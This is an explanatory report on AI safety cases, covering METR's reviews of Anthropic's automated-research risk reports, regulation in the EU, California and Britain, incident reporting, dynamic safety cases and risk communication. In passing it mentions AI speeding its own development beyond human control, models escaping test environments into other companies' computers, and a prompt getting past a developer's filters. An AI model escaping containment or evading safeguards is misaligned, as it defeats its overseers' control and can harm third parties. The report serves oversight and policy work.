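METR has also reviewed the part of Anthropic's reports on automated research. This part covers the risk that AI could speed up its own development so much that people lose control of it, or that power shifts sharply within or between countries. In February, Anthropic said there was a very low risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research. It based this partly on a survey about how its staff used Opus 4.6.

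METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. The sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". More fundamentally, the argument left out the danger that AI could greatly speed up research well before automating it completely.

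METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the absence of public reports of the model automating a key field. The safety case was therefore inadequate even though its conclusion was probably true. A reviewer asked only "Do you agree with the rating?" would have to answer "yes" and might never get to explain that the safety case was inadequate.

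METR's reviews also led to changes. Anthropic drafted revisions to the February report while METR was reviewing it, and METR published its opinion of both the original and the expected changes. METR did the same in March, when it reviewed two versions of a report on possible sabotage by Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026). Publishing both opinions lets readers see what the first draft got wrong, which the corrections would otherwise hide.

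METR had much wider access for the August report. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, drew on a private version of the report and extensive other internal data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

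These two findings are compatible, since an early warning should come before the danger. But a developer that recognises the warning late loses some of the time it was supposed to gain. Anthropic's policy refers to progress at double the rate before AI assistance. *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026) gives the main figures from a separate METR study of Anthropic between August and October. On well-specified tasks, the company was improving its models about 1.9 times as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and METR attributed roughly 80 percent of the increase to AI.

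On those figures, AI alone had raised the pace to about 1.7 times the earlier rate. That is less than a doubling, but the increase over a time without AI would be larger, because researchers were already using AI to write code in the earlier period. The study also ended three months after the July date in the risk report, and well-specified tasks are only part of research. With a margin this narrow, whether the pace has doubled depends on which baseline Anthropic chooses. Anthropic should have fixed the baseline and how to measure the pace before its models came near the threshold. METR also warned of a substantial risk that the pace would increase by a further factor of 1.3 to 3.

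### More access and more redaction

METR saw far more for this work, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the material could help other developers move faster. METR could still freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, and it could disclose that redactions had taken place and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

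A reviewer with more access sees more secrets, so its published review will almost certainly have more redactions. Such a review is still better than a lightweight one with nothing to redact. But a safety case is supposed to let readers follow the reasoning from evidence to conclusion, and here they have to trust METR for the most important steps. METR also says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were uncertain about it, so other experts might well have interpreted it differently.

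### Is METR independent enough?

How much trust METR deserves therefore matters. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised evaluators such as METR ongoing access similar to an employee's and compared the arrangement to supervisors working inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that it is not. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

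Gyges also points to METR's funding and size. METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, which is worth a lot to a research group. Some of its recent funding came through a programme funded by Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. Anthropic can also withdraw METR's access, a power that banks don't have over their regulators.

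The last objection is the strongest. The social and financial ties make bias possible, but METR's published reviews contain criticisms that a reviewer beholden to Anthropic would probably have left out. METR reported that Anthropic had miscounted a survey and that Anthropic's models might have passed a threshold. Nimrod's adviser had the formal separation that METR lacks and was far less critical. But METR agreed with the overall risk rating in May, October and November. Those ratings may have been right, but the reviews cannot show what would happen if METR concluded that Anthropic had to stop.

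The terms have since improved. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started receiving employee-like access. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the six evaluators can publish their conclusions without a company veto. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings. The article also quotes Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, as saying that evaluators need expertise and tests that others can repeat, as well as access. Repeatable tests would reduce the need to trust any one group.

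Under Anthropic's own standard, evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR relies on Anthropic for access, workspace and equipment, so its operational independence is doubtful. Anthropic is also working with other evaluators, including SecureBio and Accenture. That would help if they examine the same claims separately, but less if each reviews a different part and nobody checks the whole. A legal right of access would help more, because the company could not withdraw access after an unwelcome finding.

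### Parliament asks for the evidence

The dispute over redaction reached the British Parliament in late November, when the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee asked Anthropic to provide, by 4 December, either the full version of METR's heavily redacted study of research acceleration or an explanation of each redaction. The request did not cover the August risk report.

Anthropic refused. Pip White (2026), its head of UK and Ireland, replied on the day of the deadline that the missing material was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White said Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions. She also accepted that withholding the evidence "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

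Liam Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing the material but saw no reason why Anthropic could not show it to the committee in confidence, and he asked for a copy by 11 December.

Byrne has the better argument. Anthropic's reason is that publication would help its competitors, but a confidential copy would help them only if it leaked. The risk of a leak is real, but the company could reduce it by letting committee members read the document in a secure room. The committee would also need technical advice to learn much from the evidence. It might still disagree with METR about what the evidence means, which nobody outside METR and Anthropic can do at present.

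## Reporting to regulators and keeping the case current

The committee had to ask Anthropic for METR's evidence because Britain has no statute that requires frontier developers to show the authorities that their models are safe. The EU and California have laws on frontier models, and Britain has rules for hospital software and self-driving cars. These rules differ most in whether the developer must argue that the remaining risk is acceptable or only describe what it did about the risk.

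### High-risk systems in the EU

Article 9 of the EU's AI Act comes close to requiring a safety case. It covers high-risk systems, which include AI in medical devices that need approval from an outside body. The provider, normally the company that built the system, must judge the residual risk acceptable both for each hazard and for the system as a whole. Without the overall judgment, a company could accept 2 injuries a year from each of five hazards without noticing that they add up to 10. The provider must also test the system before sale against metrics and thresholds that it set in advance, and review the risks throughout the system's life. The Act gives no figures, so the company that makes the ventilator tool would have to defend its own limit.

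Article 13 requires the provider to give the deployer instructions that state the system's purpose, its accuracy, the known circumstances that could make it dangerous, how people should oversee it and, where appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups. A hospital buying the tool should therefore learn that early removal injured 2 of the 167 older patients in the trial. But the hospital might not see the reasoning behind the company's verdict, because the risk file is part of the technical documentation that the company keeps for regulators. A hospital that wants to check the argument should ask for it in the contract.

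Neither article applies yet. Both were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that came into force on 27 July postponed them, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The trade federation Leaseurope gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in products. According to the National Law Review, the first group includes AI used in employment and credit assessment, and the second includes medical devices. Until 2028, a company selling the ventilator tool in the EU would still have to meet the medical device rules, which have their own requirements for managing risk.

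### Model reports for general-purpose AI

EU duties for general-purpose models started earlier, in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale harms to things like public health and security. The Act presumes a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, explains how to comply. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies.

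A signatory must write a model report and normally give it to the Commission's AI Office by the time it releases the model in the EU. The report describes the model, the risk assessment and the safeguards, and includes any reports from independent evaluators. The signatory must also justify its decision to go ahead, including the safety margins it allowed, and describe foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. In safety cases, these conditions are called defeaters, and recording them in advance makes them harder to explain away later.

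The developer must update the report if it has reason to think the justification no longer holds. It must also update the report before making a change that would invalidate the justification, such as giving the model new tools. For the most capable models, it must update the report at least every six months, with some exceptions.

The AI Office is entitled to a version without commercial redactions, while the public may get only a summary. This is a better answer to Anthropic's worry about helping competitors than withholding the evidence from everybody. But the developer still chooses its own criteria for acceptable risk and does not need the AI Office's approval before release. How well the arrangement works therefore depends on whether the AI Office has enough experts to find weak steps in an argument, and on how quickly it acts when it finds one.

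### What California requires

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since January 2026, emphasizes disclosure over safety arguments. It covers developers that train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, with the most demanding duties falling on those with annual revenues above $500 million, according to the National Law Review. These large developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. All covered developers must publish a transparency report when they release a new or substantially modified model. Large developers must also include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved.

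A large developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally. The summaries are due every three months or on "another reasonable schedule", according to the California Legislature's bill analysis. This is one of the more useful duties, because a company may run its most capable model internally for months before releasing it. The summaries are exempt from public records requests.

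SB 53 sets no level of acceptable risk, and a developer can comply with a thin argument as long as it describes its practices truthfully. An earlier version would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators dropped the requirement in response to opposition, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the law, describes the law's approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management while letting government bodies check their claims. Without compulsory audits, the law relies much more on trust than on verification. New York and Illinois have nevertheless adopted similar frameworks.

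### Stronger duties that are still proposals

California may make independent testing of AI models compulsory. In September 2026 it enacted a system for certifying independent verification organisations, which State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) describes as having the expertise to review models for safety risks. The state's November recommendations would require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would also write baseline standards, widen incident reporting and gain the power to order an emergency shutdown. The state could also cap the use of AI systems to design their successors.

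None of the November recommendations is law. Gavin Newsom leaves office in January, and Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026) reports that the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation. The baseline standards would matter most for safety cases, because an auditor could then compare a developer's argument with something other than the developer's own framework.

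A national proposal in the United States would require the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to evaluate models before release, but this compulsory test could have little effect. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) objects that CAISI could not block a release, and that a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. Developers could therefore release models that an understaffed CAISI had not finished testing. The proposal also leaves "severe risk" undefined, although several of its duties depend on the term.

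The gaps that the British Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found in November included a lack of safety evidence before release, no mandatory incident reporting, and no power to halt deployment. The committee proposes a package that includes targeted legislation and a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm. Safety evidence is of limited use if nobody can stop the release after reading it, and incident reports let a regulator find out later if the evidence was wrong. A general duty to prevent harm would shift the burden onto developers, much as British safety law does for employers, but a court would struggle to apply it while the level of acceptable harm remains undefined.

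The government has not gone as far as imposing a duty to produce evidence. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) calls on nations to agree on the principle that humans must always keep control of AI. Some developers want more legislation. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes legislation on risk assessment, testing and auditing, and evaluators who work inside the company. Some of this already happens voluntarily through OpenAI's guidelines and METR's access to Anthropic, but a company can withdraw a voluntary commitment that becomes expensive.

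### Two safety cases for one hospital

Hospital software in England has stricter rules than frontier models. Two clinical safety standards, DCB0129 for manufacturers and DCB0160 for the organisations that use their products, are mandatory under the Health and Social Care Act 2012. Each requires the organisation it covers to keep a hazard log, write a clinical safety case report and appoint a clinical safety officer, who must be a registered clinician. These duties come on top of medical device regulation.

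For the ventilator tool, the company would write one case and the hospital would write the other, close to the split Inge and colleagues suggest. The hospital would also check that the company had done its part. When the company changes the software, it has to reassess the risks, and the hospital has to consider whether its own case still holds.

The split could also leave nobody responsible for a hazard. The company might assume that clinicians catch most mistakes, while the hospital assumes that the company has made mistakes rare. A good remedy is for each party to list in its safety case what it expects of the other, and for both safety officers to sign both lists. The Joint Committee on Human Rights found that AI developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to deployers, who often have fewer resources and are not in the best position to find the risks. A hospital should therefore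 closely examine any assumption that moves work from the software to its staff.

### Automated vehicles

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires safety principles under which self-driving vehicles must be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. This is a harder test than beating the average crash rate, since the average includes drunk and distracted drivers. The Act makes an authorised company responsible for how the vehicle drives and leaves much of the detail, including the evidence the company must submit, to regulations. The government has aimed to have the full scheme working in the second half of 2027. In the meantime, it asks developers, through a code of practice for trials, to prepare a safety case and publish a version of it, but the code is guidance and not law.

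The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) sets international vehicle regulations, which bind the countries that choose to apply them. Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. The manufacturer must show the approval authority that the design is free of unreasonable risk, both when a part fails and when everything works as intended. The authority also audits how the manufacturer manages safety. In January 2026, a UNECE working party approved the text of a broader regulation on automated driving, which explicitly calls for a safety case, along with track and road tests and monitoring after launch.

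### Reporting an incident, and what Cruise left out

A safety case predicts how a system will behave, and incidents are often the first sign that the prediction was wrong. Most regimes set similar deadlines for reporting them:

| Regime | Usual deadline | Shorter deadlines |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | 15 days | 10 days for a death, 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
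| EU code of practice, general-purpose models | 15 days | 10 days for a death, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| California SB 53 | 15 days | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Medical devices in Great Britain | 15 days | 10 days for a death, 2 days for a serious threat to public health |

The definitions matter more than these small differences. Under SB 53, the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. If a model broke out of a test environment and got into another company's computers without hurting anyone, its developer might have no duty to report it. The November recommendations to widen reporting came after dozens of such escapes. Near misses usually give regulators evidence with the least harm, so it makes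 little sense to require reports only after an injury.

A company can also report on time but mislead. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The Cruise car ran over her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car started to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

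Cruise staff met regulators the next day. They tried to play the video, but internet problems may have stopped officials from seeing the end, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, found that staff had relied on the video to show the dragging. Cruise's early written reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) also left it out. California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which said it learned of the dragging from another agency, suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October.

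Cruise paid modest fines of $112,500 to California's utilities commission, $1.5 million to NHTSA, and $500,000 under an agreement with federal prosecutors in which it admitted submitting a false report. Losing its permits cost it far more. GM, which had spent over $10 billion on Cruise, stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024, though it also blamed the expense and growing competition. A regulator that can suspend a system has much more influence over a large company than one that can only fine it. Secure Privacy, a compliance software firm, puts the maximum fine under SB 53 at $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2 percent of a large developer's annual revenue.

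Cruise left out the dragging, which mattered most for safety. The first impact was mainly evidence about a human driver. The dragging refuted a separate claim, that the car does no further harm after a collision, and the fault could recur in any car running the same software. Cruise later recalled 950 vehicles to fix it. An official who knew only about the first impact would have had no reason to ask for a recall. A developer can help prevent such omissions by listing, in every incident report, each claim in the safety case that the event might refute. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act adds a stronger incentive by making it an offence for a regulated company to withhold safety information or give false information, with a heavier penalty if someone is killed or seriously hurt.

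### What should reopen a case

A hospital should reread its safety case without waiting for an incident. Four kinds of event should reopen the case, and they weaken different parts of the argument.

A model update puts the test results in doubt, because they come from the old version. For a frontier model, changes outside the network may also put them in doubt, for example when the developer lets the model think for longer or connects it to laboratory equipment.

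A new use takes the system outside its operating context, and it can begin without anyone deciding on it. If doctors begin to consult the tool about patients who have been on a ventilator for months, the software and the tests have not changed, but the claim no longer covers how the tool is being used.

An incident can show that a claim in the safety case is false, or that an assumption behind it was false even though nobody was harmed. So can a new attack on the safeguards. If a student posts a prompt that gets past a developer's filters, the claim that the filters work was already false before the post, and any other claim that relies on them needs review, including claims about the developer's other models that use the same filters.

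The team can find which claims are affected by starting at the evidence in doubt and working up through the case's structure, asking at each step whether the claim above still follows. For example, if the hospital replaces its bedside monitors, the assumption about accurate readings is in doubt, and so is the limit of 20 dangerous recommendations per 1,000 patients that depends on it. The results of the staff drills may still hold. Without a written argument, the hospital would have to recheck everything or guess which parts were affected.

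### Tying indicators to claims

*Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* (Denney, Pai and Habli, 2015) proposes a way to catch such changes earlier. In a dynamic safety case, the team identifies the claims and assumptions most likely to become false, monitors data about them, works out what the data mean for the argument, and changes the system or the case in response. The American standard UL 4600, for self-driving vehicles, uses the term "safety performance indicator" for a measurement tied to a particular claim, with a threshold that puts the claim in doubt if crossed.

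For the ventilator tool, the hospital might use these:

| Claim or assumption | Indicator | Threshold for review |
|---|---|---|
| The tool is still version 1.0 | Version number that the software records each morning | Any change |
| Staff run a breathing test before removing a tube | Removals with no recorded test | More than 1 in 100 |
| Staff catch at least 4 in 5 dangerous recommendations | Wrong advice that staff miss in drills over a year | More than 1 in 5 |
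| Patients resemble those in the company's records | Patients with a condition that is rare in the records | More than 1 in 20 |

An indicator is much less useful if it isn't tied to a claim. Hospitals collect plenty of figures on software, such as how often it crashes or how many staff log in, but few of these could change anyone's mind about whether patients are safe. Checking that each claim has an indicator is also worthwhile, because a claim without one can become false without anyone noticing.

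Cârlan, Gomez and colleagues adapted the idea for general-purpose models in *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), using the cyber template by Goemans and colleagues as their example. Their system links parts of the argument to current data about the model and checks some of those parts automatically. If a new version does better on a hacking test, the system can flag the claim that the model cannot help with such attacks, so people know which part of the case to revise. This would save a lot of work because developers change their models often.

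Software can detect that a measurement has crossed a threshold, but a person still has to decide what to do about it. The method also catches only changes that somebody thought to measure, and developers can fool themselves by raising a threshold, which is easier than fixing the model. Whoever approved the original threshold should therefore approve any change to it. The hospital should apply the same rule to its four indicators, so that a busy manager can't decide alone that skipping 1 breathing test in 50 is acceptable.

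### Approving changes in advance

Reopening the whole case for every update would be slow, and a company might put off an improvement to avoid the paperwork. Under a 2022 US law, medical device manufacturers can avoid this problem by submitting a predetermined change control plan with their application to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can later make the changes it describes without a new application.

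In its guidance, the FDA asks manufacturers to describe the planned changes, provide a protocol for developing and testing them, and assess their benefits and risks. The device's intended use has to stay the same. If a change fails the tests in the protocol, the manufacturer can't release it under the plan.

Suppose the ventilator company wants to retrain the tool every year on recent records. Its plan could require testing each new version on the records of 5,000 patients whose data was not used to develop it, with a 95 percent upper bound on its rate of dangerous advice of at most 20 per 1,000 patients. To pass, a version could give dangerous advice about at most 83 of the 5,000 patients. Extending the tool to children would be outside the plan, however good the results.

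The protocol also has to prevent a version from passing only because the company tested many. If the company trains twenty versions that are all exactly at the limit and tests them on the same 5,000 records, about one will pass by luck. The plan should require either fresh records for each attempt or a stricter threshold, and it should require the company to report every failed version. These tests leave out the staff, so the hospital could add its own rule that staff must complete a drill with each retrained version before it goes into use.

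The EU's AI Act has a similar provision for systems that continue to learn after sale. If the provider determined a change in advance and the original assessment covered it, the change does not count as a substantial modification requiring a new assessment. Such a plan suits a device with one job. It would be much harder to write for a frontier model, because the developer often can't describe what the next round of training will change until that round is over.

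### When to review the ventilator tool

The hospital also needs to decide how many harmful errors in a year should reopen the case. Suppose later trials succeed and the tool enters ordinary use for 1,000 patients a year, with 3 harmful errors expected annually. Even if nothing changes, the hospital will see 1 error in some years and 5 in others. A review after every error would soon become a formality, but a high threshold would keep a dangerous tool in use for longer.

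If errors are independent, the chance of exactly *k* of them in a year with an expected number *m* is approximately

P(*k*) = e⁻ᵐ × *m*ᵏ / *k*!

This is the Poisson distribution. To find the chance of 7 or more errors when the hospital expects 3, add up P(0) to P(6) with *m* = 3, which gives 0.966, and subtract the total from 1. The result is 0.034. The same calculation for other triggers and other true rates gives:

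| Errors in a year that prompt a review | False alarm: the true rate is still 3 | Chance of a review if the rate is 6 | Chance of a review if the rate is 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 18% | 71% | 99% |
| 7 | 3% | 39% | 95% |
| 11 | 0.03% | 4% | 65% |

Seven is a reasonable trigger because it is the first number above the limit of 6, and an unchanged tool would reach it in about 1 year in 30. If the rate had risen to 12, twice the limit, the hospital would have a 95 percent chance of reviewing the case within the year. A trigger of 5 would find problems sooner but cause a needless review about every five years.

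A tool whose true rate has risen from 3 to 6 still meets the criterion, but the rate has doubled and the safety margin has gone. The hospital would want to know why, so the 39 percent in the middle column is not a false alarm rate. If it were, the trigger should be 11. Seven errors do not prove that the tool has broken the limit, because they are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3 to 14 per 1,000, so the right response is a review. The medical director can still suspend the tool immediately if a single error reveals a serious fault.

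The review should begin on the day of the seventh error, not at the end of the year. Starting then doesn't increase the false-alarm rate, since a count that reaches 7 in August will still be at least 7 in December. Because the count restarts every January, four errors in December and four in January might not trigger a review. A count over the latest twelve months avoids this problem but causes somewhat more false alarms. Even with the annual count, the hospital has about a 29 percent chance of at least one false alarm over ten years, so it should tell staff in advance that a review does not mean anyone is to blame.

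Counting injuries is also slow. At a rate of 12 a year, the seventh injury comes after about seven months on average. Dangerous recommendations are more common, at about 20 a year, and staff catch most of them before anyone is hurt. If the hospital also reviewed the case after 29 dangerous recommendations in a year, the false-alarm rate would again be about 3 percent. If the software then got worse and both rates rose by half, the count of dangerous recommendations would prompt a review within the year about 60 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent for the count of injuries.

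The hospital can count only the dangerous recommendations that somebody notices. If staff began to trust the tool too much, they would notice fewer, and the count might fall while patients were in more danger. The hospital should therefore continue the drills with deliberately wrong advice for as long as the tool is in use. It knows how many mistakes it has planted, so it can measure what share of them staff catch.

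## Choosing words, numbers and formats for a stated risk

In the hospital's trial, early removal of the tube injured 3 of 1,000 patients, and the true rate could be almost 8 per 1,000. Most people who bear that risk will never read the safety case, only a sentence or two about the risk. The same risk can seem larger or smaller depending on whether the writer calls it "unlikely", "0.3 percent" or "1 in 333". Psychologists have tested many of these choices, but mostly with statements about climate change, medicine and official statistics, so their results are only indirect evidence about AI.

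### Likelihood words

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, gives each likelihood word in its reports a numerical meaning. *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) tested whether readers understand the words as intended. The study showed 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report and asked what probability each sentence was meant to convey. Some volunteers saw only the words, some could also open a table of definitions, and the rest saw a numerical range beside the word in every sentence.

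| Term | IPCC meaning | Median reading with no number in the sentence | Median reading with a range in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Above 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Below 10% | 33% | 17% |

Without numbers, the typical reader did not distinguish between "unlikely" and "very unlikely". The wording of the sentences may explain some of this, because three of the six that used these terms contained a double negative, such as "unlikely" that storms "will not become more intense". But Budescu and colleagues found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same term.

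The table of definitions helped little. Volunteers who could open it gave ranges for these four terms that fully matched the IPCC's 13.5 percent of the time, compared with 6.1 percent for volunteers who saw only the words. Putting numbers in the sentence helped more, cutting the share of best estimates outside the IPCC's range from 53 to 41 percent. So if a developer defines "low" in an appendix, most readers will probably keep using their own definition.

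*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes a larger study with almost 11,000 responses in 17 languages. In every sample, people placed the terms closer to 50 percent than the IPCC intended. Fordham University, where Budescu works, reports that adding numbers doubled the share of correct readings for the most extreme terms. Even so, only about 40 percent of people gave percentages that matched the definitions. Budescu told Verma, Howgego and Padma that some people may have let their beliefs about the climate influence their answers. People with strong views about AI could easily do the same.

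Budescu would also change the definitions to fit ordinary usage. Definitions based on how Americans use the words matched about 40 percent of British and Australian interpretations, while the IPCC's matched 26 percent. New definitions would help with probabilities in the middle of the scale, but not with very small ones. The IPCC's lowest term, "exceptionally unlikely", covers everything below 1 percent, so it would apply to both the ventilator tool's 3 in 1,000 and a one-in-ten-million chance of a catastrophe.

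In medicine, words tend to make small risks sound larger. *Words or numbers?* (Büchter, Fechtelpeter and colleagues, 2014) reviewed ten randomised trials and found that common verbal descriptions led people to overestimate the risk of side effects. In an experiment on cancer treatment, *Communicating tailored risk information of cancer treatment side effects*, people who read only words gave higher and less accurate estimates than people who read words and numbers. After accounting for the experiment's other factors, the format explained 36 percent of the remaining variation in estimates, and it mattered most for rare side effects. A company that leaves out numbers to avoid frightening patients may therefore have the opposite effect.

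People's interpretations of a word like "unlikely" are harder to predict when it describes an AI catastrophe. According to research reviewed in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), people take the same word to mean a higher probability when the event is more common or when its consequences are more severe. A catastrophe is both rare and severe, so its rarity lowers the probability people infer, while its severity raises it. Anthropic's "low" is even harder to interpret because it describes expected harm, not just likelihood.

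### Percentages, counts and comparisons

A writer using numbers can express the same result in several ways. The comparisons below use the clinicians' rate without the tool, 6 injuries per 1,000 patients.

| Format | Ventilator example |
|---|---|
| Percentage | 0.3% of patients are injured |
| Count with a fixed denominator | 3 in every 1,000 patients are injured, compared with 6 in every 1,000 without the tool |
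| "1 in x" | 1 in 333 patients is injured |
| Relative risk | The tool cuts the risk of injury by 50% |
| Absolute difference | The tool prevents 3 injuries per 1,000 patients |
| Number needed to treat | Using the tool for 333 patients prevents one injury |

Freeman, Kerr and colleagues (2021), in *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19*, compared the first three formats in a survey of 2,500 people in Britain. Participants saw five risks of death, from 0.1 to 20 percent, and rated each on a slider from "very low risk" (0) to "very high risk" (100). For risks of 1 percent or more, people who saw "1 in x" gave ratings about 30 points higher than people who saw percentages. Ratings were roughly 10 points higher than for percentages with counts out of 100, and 13 points higher with counts out of 1,000. The format mattered less at 0.1 percent, so it might also matter less for the ventilator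 tool.

*Numerical format and public perception of foreign immigration growth rates* discusses one possible explanation, that people can picture the "1" as an individual. The "1 in X" format also makes comparisons awkward, because 1 in 333 is a smaller risk than 1 in 167 even though 333 is the larger number. A fixed denominator avoids this, because it is easy to see that 3 in 1,000 is half of 6 in 1,000.

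There is less agreement about whether percentages or counts are easier to understand. In another experiment by Freeman and colleagues, people rated "120 out of 1,000" as less clear and riskier than "12%". But *Impact Assessment Card* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) reports, from its review of earlier work, that counts help people who are less comfortable with numbers. *Evidence-based risk communication*, a systematic review, found the comparison inconclusive. Freeman and colleagues recommend relying mainly on percentages and adding a count out of 10,000 for balance. For the ventilator tool, it seems better to give the count out of 1,000 first, with the percentage in brackets, because the hospital states its limit that way and treats roughly 1,000 patients a year.

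Counts have a clearer advantage when the reader has to combine several probabilities. Suppose the tool gives dangerous advice for 2 percent of patients, and staff question 80 percent of the dangerous advice and 5 percent of the sound advice. The chance that a questioned recommendation is dangerous is easier to work out with natural frequencies, which are counts that start from one group of people and divide it up. Of 1,000 patients, 20 get dangerous advice, and staff question it in 16 cases. The other 980 get sound advice, and staff question it in 49 cases. So 16 of the 65 questioned recommendations, or about a quarter, are dangerous.

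*Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks* reports a randomised trial in which 329 medical and psychology students attempted similar problems about medical tests. With natural frequencies, 36.2 percent got the right answer, compared with 21.6 percent with odds and likelihood ratios. Almost two thirds still got it wrong with the better format, so a writer who knows the answer should state it rather than leave readers to work it out.

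The choice between relative and absolute risk matters more. "Cuts the risk by 50 percent" would be true whether the tool reduced injuries from 600 to 300 per 1,000 or from 2 to 1 per million. *Evidence-based risk communication* found that absolute risks and visual aids can improve patients' understanding, while the number needed to treat can reduce it. The relative figure also hides the uncertainty in both rates, so the hospital should state each rate instead of advertising a 50 percent reduction. Frontier developers face the same problem when they report only how much a model adds to an existing risk, because a 10 percent increase means little to a reader who doesn't know the starting level.

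Whatever the format, the reader needs to know which people the number describes and over what period. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a guide for writers of patient decision aids, recommends "Every year 10% of those with pre-diabetes will develop diabetes" over "The chance of developing diabetes is 10%". In the ventilator trial, the rate for patients aged 70 or over was about 12 per 1,000, so a leaflet stating "your risk is 0.3 percent" would seriously mislead a 75-year-old.

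### Uncertainty and trust

Organisations often leave out uncertainty because they expect it to reduce trust in them. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people. In one, participants read that Britain had an estimated 1,484,000 unemployed people. Some saw only that number, some also saw a minimum and a maximum, and others read that there was some uncertainty and the number could be somewhat higher or lower.

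Across the four experiments, a numerical range reduced trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations and had no detectable effect on trust in its source. The verbal hedge reduced trust in the number by 0.55 standard deviations and trust in the source by 0.21. Van der Bles and colleagues then ran a field experiment on the BBC News website with 1,531 readers of a real article on unemployment. Readers who saw "3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)" thought the number was less certain than readers who saw only "3.9%", but they trusted it and the statisticians about as much.

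Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, found much the same with 10,519 people in 12 countries, using the share of older COVID-19 patients who needed hospital care. In a second study, with 2,309 people in Britain, ranges also did little harm when the numbers were forecasts. However, Kerr and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people who saw a range for future COVID-19 deaths expressed less trust in scientists than people who saw a single number.

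A small loss of trust in the number isn't necessarily bad. If the hospital's estimate is based on only three injuries, a patient who trusts "3 per 1,000" a little less after seeing the range understands the estimate better.

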